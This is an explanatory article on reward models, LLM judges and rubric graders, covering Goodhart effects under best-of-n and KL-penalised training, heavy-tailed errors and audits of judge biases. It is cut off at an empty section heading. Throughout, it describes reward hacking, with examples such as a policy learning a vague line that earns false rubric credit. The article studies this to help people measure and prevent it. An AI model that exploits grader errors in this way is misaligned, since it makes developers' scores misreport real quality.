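# How reliable reward models and LLM judges are, and what happens when a model is optimised against them

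## Reward models, LLM judges and how a policy is trained against them

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. In post-training, developers train it to answer questions, follow instructions and write working code. Much of post-training uses scores. The model writes an answer, another program gives it a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use the same kind of score in testing to compare two models or decide whether a new version is good enough to release.

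A *grader* is any model or program whose score developers use to evaluate or train another model. The model being trained is the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that gives a probability to each possible answer. Developers want answers that are true, useful and safe. No grader measures those properties directly, but its score usually rises with them. The score is called a *proxy score* when the policy is trained to increase it. How far it can rise without the answers improving depends first on how the grader works.

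### Reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on a *reward model*, which is trained, usually on pairs of ranked answers, to give an answer a numerical score. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can answer users' questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit the reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The second step uses comparisons because most people find it far easier to pick the better of two texts than to write an ideal one.

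The usual formula for turning comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give A 73%. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself, and it can't be compared with a 2.0 from another reward model.

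Developers build the grader by adding a small layer to a language model. The layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into one number. The training loss for each pair is −ln P(chosen over rejected). If the annotator in the example chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.31, and the update pushes B's score up and A's down. Lambert notes that developers commonly make a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

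This loss doesn't account for why annotators chose an answer. If they often picked the longer of two answers, a reward model can lower its loss by giving longer answers higher scores, even if the annotators preferred those answers for other reasons. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists response length, formatting quirks and annotator biases among the superficial features that preference-trained reward models tend to overfit to.

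Two types of reward model use correctness labels instead of preferences. An outcome reward model learns from solutions marked right or wrong and estimates, at every token, the probability that the whole solution is correct. A process reward model learns from labels on each step of the reasoning and scores each step.

### LLM judges and verifiers

An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to score, classify or compare answers. It needs no preference data. A developer writes the instructions in ordinary language, and the same model can judge both medical advice and poetry. In a comparison, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one. In direct scoring, it reads one answer and returns a score, which the training program rescales to between 0 and 1.

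The information a judge is given besides the response matters a good deal. Gunjal and colleagues trained one policy on a judge's marks from 1 to 10, and another on marks from a judge that also had a reference answer to compare with. They tested both on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of clinical conversations, for which physicians wrote the marking criteria. The policy trained without reference answers scored 23.9%, and the policy trained with them scored 31.7%.

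A *verifier* checks whether an answer is correct or meets a stated criterion. In mathematics, it can be a few lines of code that compare the final answer with the known one and return 1 or 0. In programming, it runs a suite of tests. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Lambert describes as the newest type of post-training. An exact check depends less on taste than a preference does, but it is narrow. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a check on the final answer ignores the reasoning behind it, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. A verifier can also be a language model when the task is to check whether a paragraph meets a requirement written in prose.

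### Rubric graders

Most of what people ask a language model has no answer key. A reply to a worried patient can be accurate and still omit an important warning. To score such answers, a *rubric* lists weighted criteria for one particular prompt. Criteria with positive weights describe what the answer should contain, and those with negative weights describe faults it should avoid. A verifier, in practice a language model, decides whether each criterion holds.

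*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward as the total weight of the positive criteria that an answer meets, plus the total absolute weight of the negative criteria that it avoids, divided by the sum of all absolute weights. The reward therefore lies between 0 and 1.

A hypothetical rubric for a question about a painkiller has three criteria, weighted 5, 3 and 2, and a fault weighted −2. One answer meets the first two criteria, misses the third and avoids the fault.

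| Criterion | Weight | In the answer | Points, graded correctly | Points, with one false credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the likely cause of the pain | 5 | yes | 5 | 5 |
| Explains when to seek urgent care | 3 | yes | 3 | 3 |
| States the maximum daily dose | 2 | no | 0 | 2 |
| Recommends an unneeded antibiotic | −2 | no | 2 | 2 |
| Total out of 12 | | | 10 (score 0.83) | 12 (score 1.00) |

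The last column gives the score if the grader wrongly credits the third criterion, perhaps because the answer contains the line "do not exceed the recommended dose". The score rises from 0.83 to 1.00, but the answer is no better because it still does not tell the patient the dose.

The same answer can get a different score under other formulas. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), HealthBench subtracts points for faults, divides by the positive points available and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The correctly graded answer above would score 8/10 = 0.80 under this formula. An empty answer, which contains no faults, would score 0, compared with 2/12 = 0.17 under the formula in the table. Gunjal and colleagues avoid negative weights by rewording faults as positive criteria ("The response avoids misinformation"). They also point out that a plain verifier is a special case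 of a rubric, with one criterion of weight 1.

Developers also differ in how much they leave to the judge. It can assess each criterion in a separate call, assess all of them in one call, or read the whole rubric and return a single overall score, which leaves no separate scores to combine. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall with the single score, but noted that explicit weights are easier to inspect.

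Because each prompt needs its own rubric, language models often write the rubrics too. In the same experiments, a model wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, working from a reference answer. Policies trained on these rubrics scored 35.9% on HealthBench, compared with 34.8% for human-written rubrics and 32.0% for rubrics a model wrote without a reference answer. Model-written rubrics were therefore adequate when the model had a good answer to work from. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), by researchers at Meta, lists common defects in rubrics. Rubrics may lack coverage, mix separate qualities in one criterion, reward the opposite of what they should, or repeat themselves. Repetition is harmful because two criteria that measure the same quality unintentionally double its weight.

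### Why graders replaced people

Reinforcement learning requires more scoring than any human workforce of reasonable size could do. Gunjal and colleagues used sets of about 20,000 prompts and drew 16 answers to each, which makes 320,000 answers in one pass over a set. At two minutes per answer, a person would need more than 10,000 hours to score them, or about five years of full-time work, and the training program cannot make its next update until the scores arrive. If each answer is scored on a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, the same pass requires roughly 2 to 6 million separate decisions.

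Cost also influences which model does the grading. Mahmoud and colleagues tested candidate verifiers on 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, comparing their judgments with the majority vote of three frontier models. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on about 92% of criteria in both fields, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. The more accurate verifier costs substantially more to run, which the researchers say is partly why weak verifiers remain common.

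The third motive is to train models on tasks where answers can't be checked exactly. Answer checking works for mathematics and code, but a developer who wants to train a model on medical advice or long-form writing needs another source of scores. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics now make training possible where no exact check exists, and add a score for the quality of the reasoning where one does.

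*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model series from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes rule-based verifiers and test cases as the typical tools for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, DeepSeek has replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number, with a "generative reward model" that evaluates answers with the help of rubrics. This grader is the policy itself, trained both to answer and to judge with what the report describes as a minimal set of human annotations. The report calls the resulting scores highly robust, which is the developer's own assessment. An obvious weakness is that if the policy gets a fact wrong when answering, it may get the same fact wrong when grading.

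Outside training, LLM judges score model answers for public benchmarks and leaderboards, screen prompts and replies for unsafe content, and check whether a generated answer agrees with the documents it draws on.

### Two ways to optimise a score

The simpler procedure, *best-of-n*, draws n answers from the policy, scores them all with the grader and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change, so all the improvement comes from selection. Developers can also train the policy on the selected answers, a method called rejection sampling.

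Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Gunjal's and Mahmoud's teams both used group relative policy optimisation, which draws a group of answers to one prompt, scores each, and compares each score with the group's average. It then raises the probability of answers above the average and lowers that of answers below it. If one answer contains the vague line about the recommended dose and scores 1.00, while otherwise equal answers score 0.83, the update makes the vague line more likely. After thousands of updates, the policy may write it every time.

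Standard RLHF adds a brake. Wang and colleagues write the quantity to be maximised as

average score − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's answers have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Suppose training could raise the average score from 2.0 to 3.5 at a divergence of 10. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 1.0 and the total is 2.5, which is better than the 2.0 the policy would get without changing. With β = 0.2, the penalty is 2.0 and the total is 1.5, which is worse. Because the penalty depends only on the size of the divergence, it restrains real improvements as much as changes that exploit the grader. A larger n, a longer run or a smaller β will increase the optimisation pressure on the score and on any errors it contains.

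### Random error and artifacts

A grader's errors can be random or systematic, and optimisation can do more harm when they are systematic. If a judge's marks scatter randomly around the right value with a standard deviation of 1 point, a single mark is unreliable, but the average over 100 answers has a standard deviation of only 0.1. In training, random errors favour a given habit about as often as they count against it, so the policy learns nothing consistent from them. They do slow learning down and make best-of-n keep some answers that scored well only by luck.

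An *artifact* is a systematic error in which the grader rewards or punishes a feature that does not make the answer better or worse. For example, a judge might add half a point to every answer with a bulleted list. If all the answers contain lists, their average score is half a point too high, whether there are 100 answers or 100,000. Each update then pushes the policy towards lists. Asking the same judge to grade an answer again doesn't help, because it adds the same half point each time.

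Real graders can err mostly in one direction. Among the candidates that Mahmoud and colleagues tested, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, disagreed with the panel on 38.1% of medical judgments. It credited a criterion that the panel rejected in 37.1% of all judgments, and was stricter than the panel in only 1.0%. Such leniency becomes a problem in training when some kinds of text get more undeserved credit than others, because a policy can learn to produce those kinds. Leniency spread evenly over all answers would do little damage, since it would leave their ranking unchanged.

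### A measure and a target

When a developer uses a grader to score a fixed set of answers, the answers do not depend on the grader, and the result is distorted only by the grader's errors on those answers. During training, the policy changes its answers in response to the scores and moves towards texts that the grader overrates. An error rate measured on the old answers may therefore not hold for the new ones. Goodhart's law, now usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a point the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975.

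For this reason, a careful experiment also scores the policy with a better grader that is kept out of training. This *reference score* is used to check the proxy score. Mahmoud and colleagues use three frontier models from different companies as reference graders. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a stronger judge from another model family re-grades the policy's answers every 20 training steps. Neither paper treats its stronger judges as infallible. Each model on Mahmoud's panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, but all three could still share errors.

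A test result is harder to interpret when the model that marks the answers also graded them in training. In the main comparison by Gunjal and colleagues, rubric rewards beat direct 1-to-10 marks by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, where GPT-4o-mini both gave the training rewards and marked the test answers. The gain was 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where a program reads off the chosen letter in most cases. Because the two tests cover different fields, the difference between these gains cannot be used to estimate how much the shared judge inflated the HealthBench figure. The 7% gain is still safer evidence of better answers, because matching the judge's preferences does not make a chosen letter correct.

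## Why optimisation finds a grader's errors: the theory

A grader can agree well with true quality on a sample of ordinary answers and still lead a policy in the wrong direction, because optimisation changes which answers the grader has to score. An example with only three possible answers shows how this can happen.

### A good grader with one rare mistake

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) describes a model that can give only three answers to one prompt. The proxy score is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature that the grader picked up from the preference data.

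| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This grader looks good on the model's ordinary output. Its scores correlate with true quality at 0.88, and when two randomly drawn answers differ, it ranks the better one higher 92% of the time. (These two figures, and the results below for best-of-n and for particular values of β, are calculated from Gans's numbers and do not appear in his paper.) All its ranking mistakes involve C, which is the worst answer and gets the highest score. An audit of 50 random answers would include C once on average, and 36% of such audits would miss it.

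Best-of-n returns C whenever C is among the n draws, because C scores highest. Each draw has a 0.98 probability of not being C, so the probability of returning C is 1 − 0.98^n. Best-of-n returns B only if every draw is B, which has probability 0.49^n. In the remaining cases it returns A.

| n | Returns A | Returns B | Returns C | Mean proxy score | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
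| 4 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 72% | under 0.1% | 28% | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 100 | 13% | under 0.1% | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

At first, selection mostly replaces B with A, which improves quality. C's share grows more slowly, by at most two percentage points per extra draw, because C is rare. By n = 4 little of B is left, so further draws mostly replace A with C. Each such replacement raises the score by 0.02 and lowers the quality by 0.5. True quality peaks at n = 4, is lower than with no selection from n = 19, and eventually approaches 0.4. The mean proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady progress.

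The grader's average error changes sign as n grows. The mean score is 0.19 below the mean quality at n = 1 and 0.17 above it at n = 100, although each answer's score stays the same. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and so tends to overpay.

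Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same result. Under the policy that maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. With a very large β, the probabilities barely change. At β = 0.05, B's share has dropped to 5% and mean quality has risen to 0.857. Mean quality peaks at about 0.862 near β = 0.034, then falls to 0.784 at β = 0.01 and 0.555 at β = 0.005. Gans shows that as β approaches zero, the policy gives answer C every time.

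As β falls, true quality rises as long as it has a positive covariance with the proxy score among the answers the policy *currently* gives, and it peaks when that covariance reaches zero. Khalaf and colleagues derive a matching condition for a softened version of best-of-n. In the three-answer example, the correlation starts at 0.88 and falls to almost −1 at β = 0.01, where the policy gives almost only A and C, and the worse of the two has the higher score. Agreement measured on the starting model's answers therefore predicts how the first steps of optimisation affect true quality, but it can be a very poor predictor for later steps.

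### How far best-of-n moves the model

Researchers often plot quality against the distance from the starting model, so that they can compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning on one scale. For best-of-n, they usually calculate the KL divergence as

log n − (n − 1)/n

where log is the natural logarithm. The formula follows from a short argument about percentiles. Replace each answer's score with its percentile u among the starting model's answers, written as a number from 0 to 1. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, so its density is 1. The best of n answers lies below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, and the winner's density is therefore n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over the winners, or log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). For the winner of n draws, the average of log u is −1/n, which gives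 the formula.

The result is 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16, 3.62 for n = 100 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Once n is large, multiplying the number of draws by ten adds only about 2.3.

The argument assumes continuous scores with no ties. Many papers treated the formula as exact for any language model, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most raise the better output's probability from 50% to 100%, so the true distance never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. In the three-answer example, the true distances at n = 4, 16 and 100 are 0.47, 1.01 and 3.10, each below the formula's value, and the distance can never exceed log 50, or about 3.91.

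The bound is close when the same answer is unlikely to turn up twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no single answer has a probability above δ, the bound is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. If the most likely wording of a long answer has a probability of one in a billion, the error at n = 100 is below 0.00002, which is negligible. The bound can be far too high when the answer is a multiple-choice letter, or when a pass-or-fail verifier gives thousands of different answers the same score.

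They also prove that, by the grader's scores, best-of-n can beat a single draw from the starting model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 80% for n = 4, 94% for n = 16 and 99% for n = 100. Most of the possible wins therefore come at small n. Going from 16 draws to 100 can add only a few percentage points to the win rate, but in the three-answer example it turns a mild drop from peak quality into a severe one.

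### Which errors do harm

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case of a harmless error, a grader that adds the same constant to every true score. The constant doesn't change which answers best-of-n picks or the optimum of KL-penalised training. It can even vary from prompt to prompt, because only the differences between scores for the same prompt matter.

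Doubling every score a grader gives doesn't change which answers best-of-n picks, but it has the same effect on KL-penalised training as halving the penalty coefficient β. Replacing a reward model with one that ranks answers identically on a wider scale would therefore increase the optimisation pressure, unless the developer also raised β.

Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified when it fails to preserve the true objective's ranking. Some ranking errors matter much more than others, and Gans's general formula for the trained policy shows one reason. The spurious feature affects mean quality only through the average of e^(0.4 × feature/β) among answers of equal quality. If the feature is equally common in good and bad answers, that average is the same at every quality level and cancels out, so quality rises just as it would under a perfect grader with a somewhat larger β. The three-answer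 example ends badly because the feature is strongest in the worst answer.

A grader's errors also cause harm only if the optimiser can reach the outputs they affect. Wang and colleagues expect trouble mainly far from the starting point, because strong optimisation pushes a policy towards kinds of answers that were rare in the grader's training data, where its scores are least reliable. That is plausible, but errors on answers the model already gives often can also do harm, as Wahi shows in an example with five possible outputs and two flawed graders. The first grader overrates two poor outputs that together have a starting probability of 4%. Under best-of-n, true quality rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10 as n grows. The second grader gives a score of 0.90 to a worthless output that the model already produces half the time. With this grader, quality falls without improving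 first, to 0.18 at n = 2 and 0.05 at n = 4 by direct calculation from Wahi's figures.

So distance from the starting model is a poor measure of risk by itself. In another of Wahi's examples, the grader overrates only one output. A policy that moved away from that output has a KL divergence of 0.28 from the starting model, and the grader overrates it by 0.15 on average. Another policy has a KL divergence of only 0.013, but the grader overrates it by 0.40 on average because it moved towards the overrated output.

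The KL divergence between the original and optimised policies limits how much the grader's average error can change. If all the grader's errors fall within an interval of width M, the change is at most M × √(KL/2). With M = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.02, the limit is 0.05, which is a useful guarantee. At a divergence of 2 the limit is M, which adds no information because the average of errors within that interval can never change by more than M. The best-of-n formula for the divergence passes 2 at n = 20, so a developer who relies on it gets no protection from this bound at n = 20 or above.

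### Heavy-tailed errors

The ceiling also requires the errors to be limited in size, but reward model scores often have no fixed maximum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as true quality plus an error and finds that the effect of a few enormous errors depends on how quickly large errors become rare.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. Formally, e^(tx) × P(error > x) grows without limit for every positive t. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

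Suppose a policy raises the probability of answers with errors above some threshold T to 10/T. These answers add at least 10 to the average score, whatever T is. The KL divergence is roughly 10/T multiplied by the logarithm of how many times likelier they have become. If the starting probability of exceeding T is 1/T³, a power law, the divergence is 0.15 at T = 1,000 and 0.0003 at T = 1,000,000. If the starting probability is e^(−T), it is about 10 at both thresholds. Under the power law, a policy can therefore get the same gain in score with an arbitrarily small divergence, by giving more extreme answers more rarely. With β = 0.1, the penalty for a gain of 10 would be 0.00003 at T = 1,000,000.

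In the second case, true quality barely changes because 99.999% of the answers come from nearly the same distribution as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error makes the proxy score heavy-tailed while true quality is light-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score, yet their KL divergence from the starting model is near zero and their true quality is no higher. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law. The proof does not require the error to be independent of quality.

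The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that in practice the score and the divergence would both keep growing, in which case quality might grow too. But the proof does show that if the grader's errors have heavy tails, keeping the divergence small is not enough to ensure that a higher score reflects higher quality.

They also prove that if the error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises average quality without limit. This result requires independence, and errors that merely average zero at every quality level are not enough. For example, a grader might be exactly right about very good and very bad answers but make large random errors, in both directions, about mediocre ones. Nearly all the answers with extremely high scores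 will then be mediocre ones whose errors happened to be large and positive, because superb answers are so much rarer. Selecting for still higher scores then mostly selects for larger errors and adds hardly any quality.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. The small model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify. The team also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the best one they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average score, at a KL divergence above 13. This is fair evidence against catastrophically heavy tails in those two models, although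 light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

A grader can be unsafe to optimise against even if its errors are light-tailed. Other experiments have found that quality falls as optimisation continues, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are not independent. Limiting the score to a fixed range, as rubric graders and pass-or-fail verifiers do, removes heavy tails. But it can introduce a new error if the real outcomes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading program with a capped reward would receive the same penalty for a very large loss as for an even larger one. Optimisation can also still find errors in a bounded score, as in the three-answer example, where every score lies between 0 and 1.

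### Four possible curves

Khalaf and colleagues show that true quality can follow four types of curve as optimisation increases. People often picture only one of these, in which quality rises, peaks and falls. Measured accuracy follows this curve in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), where best-of-n accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rises and then falls as n grows. The three-answer example produces all four types if the true qualities are swapped among the answers and the probabilities and proxy scores stay the same. The figures are again simple arithmetic.

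| Curve | Quality of the answers scored 0.48, 0.62, 0.64 | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.508 | 0.612 | 0.683 | 0.860 |
| Rise, then fall | 0.6, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.743 | 0.844 | 0.762 | 0.466 |
| Fall, then rise | 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.508 | 0.450 | 0.538 | 0.834 |
| Immediate decline | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.743 | 0.602 | 0.545 | 0.427 |

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four ways true quality can change as a model is optimised against a proxy, based on how quality relates to the proxy score among the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring answers. If quality rises with the score among the lowest-scoring answers but falls with it among the highest-scoring ones, optimisation first improves quality and then reduces it. If quality falls with the score at the low end and rises with it at the high end, quality first drops and later recovers,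 which they call "reward grokking". Steady improvement requires quality to rise with the score at both ends, and immediate decline requires it to fall at both.

The start of a curve is a poor predictor of its end. Quality rises up to n = 4 whether the grader will keep improving it or will soon start to reduce it. A developer who stopped at n = 4 in the third row would reject a grader that greatly improves quality by n = 100.

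The curve can turn more than once, although their theorem allows at most one turn for any bounded measure of true quality. Suppose an answer's quality is 1 if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. The average quality is then 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 50 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so the curve turns twice. The theorem's conclusion does hold when quality turns at most once as the proxy percentile rises. That may be a reasonable guess for many graders, but a developer would have to check it.

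### What the theory leaves open

All of these results assume that the grader's errors are known. Gans and Wahi specify the true quality of every possible output. HedgeTune, a procedure from Khalaf and colleagues, calculates the best n for a given grader, but it needs pairs of proxy and true scores, so someone must first obtain reference scores for a good sample of answers. Wahi says that validating his error bound for a real evaluator is "a separate empirical problem". The mathematics can show that a certain pattern of errors would do harm under a certain amount of optimisation pressure, but not whether a particular reward model or judge has that pattern or how large its errors are.

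A grader's rare errors are hard to measure because an audit can easily miss them. Suppose one answer in 100,000 contains some odd feature that the grader badly overrates. An audit of 1,000 ordinary answers has a 1% chance of including an example. A training pass with 320,000 answers, the number Gunjal and colleagues used, would produce about three, and each could get a high score and become a little more likely in the next round.

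## What audits on fixed texts find in graders

Researchers usually start with an audit on fixed texts to learn which errors a grader makes. They take existing answers, change one feature that should not affect the verdict, such as an answer's length or the order of two answers, and measure how the scores change. Everything else stays the same, so any consistent change in the scores must come from that feature.

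### How an audit isolates one feature

A judge sometimes changes its verdict when given the same prompt again, so an audit has to separate this noise from the effect of editing the prompt. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent 13,251 altered prompts to each of 15 graders, and sent the 972 original prompts twice. They subtract the share of verdicts that change on repetition from the share that change after an edit. If 9% of verdicts change after an edit and 3% on repetition, the edit accounts for about 6 percentage points. They count an effect as a bias only when the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above 5 points.

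An audit's result also depends on which answer the auditor edits. A judge that dislikes padding will still pick the better answer if the auditor pads only the worse one, so it looks unbiased. The error appears only when the auditor pads the better answer. CALM, a benchmark of judge biases, pads only the worse answer, so Lukassen and colleagues, who build on it, added a test that pads the better one.

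An edit can also accidentally change an answer's quality. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), human annotators compared 250 lengthened answers and 250 with an altered emotional tone with the originals, to check that the edits had not made the answers worse.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Many audits also compare a grader's verdicts with human labels. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which they agree, but this can be high even if the grader is almost useless. If a person accepts 95 of 100 answers, a judge that accepts all 100 will agree with the person 95% of the time without identifying any of the five answers the person rejected.

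| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 91 | 4 | 95 |
| Person rejects | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

They agree on 92 answers. But the judge caught only one of the five bad answers, and a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with the person 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater accepts,

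kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here c = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is 0.015/0.095, or about 0.16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The judge that accepts everything gets 0.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In March and April 2026, Norman, Rivera and Hughes audited 21 LLM judges from nine providers for *Reliability without Validity* (2026), collecting about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with human expert preferences, JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer.

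They measured order bias by showing every pair in both orders and counting how often the answer in the first position won. The bias is the distance between that rate and the 50% expected from a fair judge. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes after a swap. Repeat reliability is how well a judge agrees with itself when it sees the same prompt several times, with 1 for perfect agreement. These measures can diverge, as the results for five of the judges show.

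| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Repeat reliability, MT-Bench | Order bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.977 | 0.038 | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.988 | 0.125 | 22% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.959 | 0.047 | 38% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.992 | 0.192 | 37% |

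Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study and had the largest order bias. Norman and colleagues call this the consistency–bias paradox. The two can occur together because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, but it would be right about half the time if the better answer were equally likely to come first or second. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proves more generally that a judge's reliability and validity do not limit each other.

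A grader with a small order bias can still give unstable verdicts. Minimax M2.7 had an order bias of only 0.020 on MT-Bench, yet its verdict changed on 18% of pairs when the two answers swapped positions. Some changes favoured the first position and others the second, so they nearly cancelled out in the average.

The judges' ranking depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A judge that predicts which answer people will like may therefore be poor at identifying the correct one. The best recent judges are good at identifying correct answers, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the JudgeBench labels 96% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

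In the paper's best-known result, the judges matched the human preference in 79% to 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, but their kappas were between 0.38 and 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it. With three equally common labels (A, B and tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The agreement percentage leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them, so much of the gap probably arises because the judges are bad at recognising ties. When people have a clear preference, the judges do well, and better than the kappas alone suggest.

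All the judges used the same English prompt template. The researchers switched off or limited built-in reasoning where they could, so the figures may not hold for the same models when they reason before answering.

### Order of presentation

A judge reads two answers in sequence, and their order can affect a close decision. In the audit by Norman and colleagues, the average flip rate, or how often swapping the answers changes the verdict, rose from 10% on MT-Bench to 17% on the harder JudgeBench, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more stable. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compares flips with correctness for four judges on JudgeBench. The judges' original verdicts were right 60% to 69% of the time when the verdict stayed the same after a swap, but only 47% to 51% of the time, about chance, when it changed.

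The size of the bias depends on the task as well as the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an order bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench. But *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on pairs of summaries and found that it chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first in both orders once. The counts for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were 68 and 38, a much weaker preference.

Part of the order bias in some audits comes from how the auditor reads the verdict. To save money, an auditor can skip the judge's full reply and check only whether A or B is more likely to be its first word. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that this shortcut overstated order bias in every condition they tested. Three Qwen3 judges didn't begin their replies with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, and when the shortcut forced a choice, it returned whichever answer was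 listed first. The shortcut changed measured order bias by 42 percentage points, but changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of ten conditions.

Lukassen and colleagues report that the five LLM judges from 2026 they tested hardly changed their verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. That fits the results for the strongest judges in the larger audit, but the cheaper models that developers often use for training can still have a serious order bias.

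### Length

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so a judge can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Length bias is hard to audit because a preference for longer answers may be justified. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found a correlation of less than 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges. They conclude that length bias has become small, at least with their prompt.

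*Judging the Judges* (2026) expanded 50 answers without adding facts and asked judges to compare each with its original. On a measure where 0 means indifference, three judges favoured the padded answers by 0.24 to 0.44. The same judges did recognise quality, choosing a complete answer over a truncated one 88% to 100% of the time.

The edited pairs are better evidence about padding, although 50 is a small sample. A correlation over unedited answers mixes the effect of length with the effects of everything else that differs between them, and it can be near zero if extra length raises a judge's scores for some answers and lowers them for others.

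### Tone, citations and reputation

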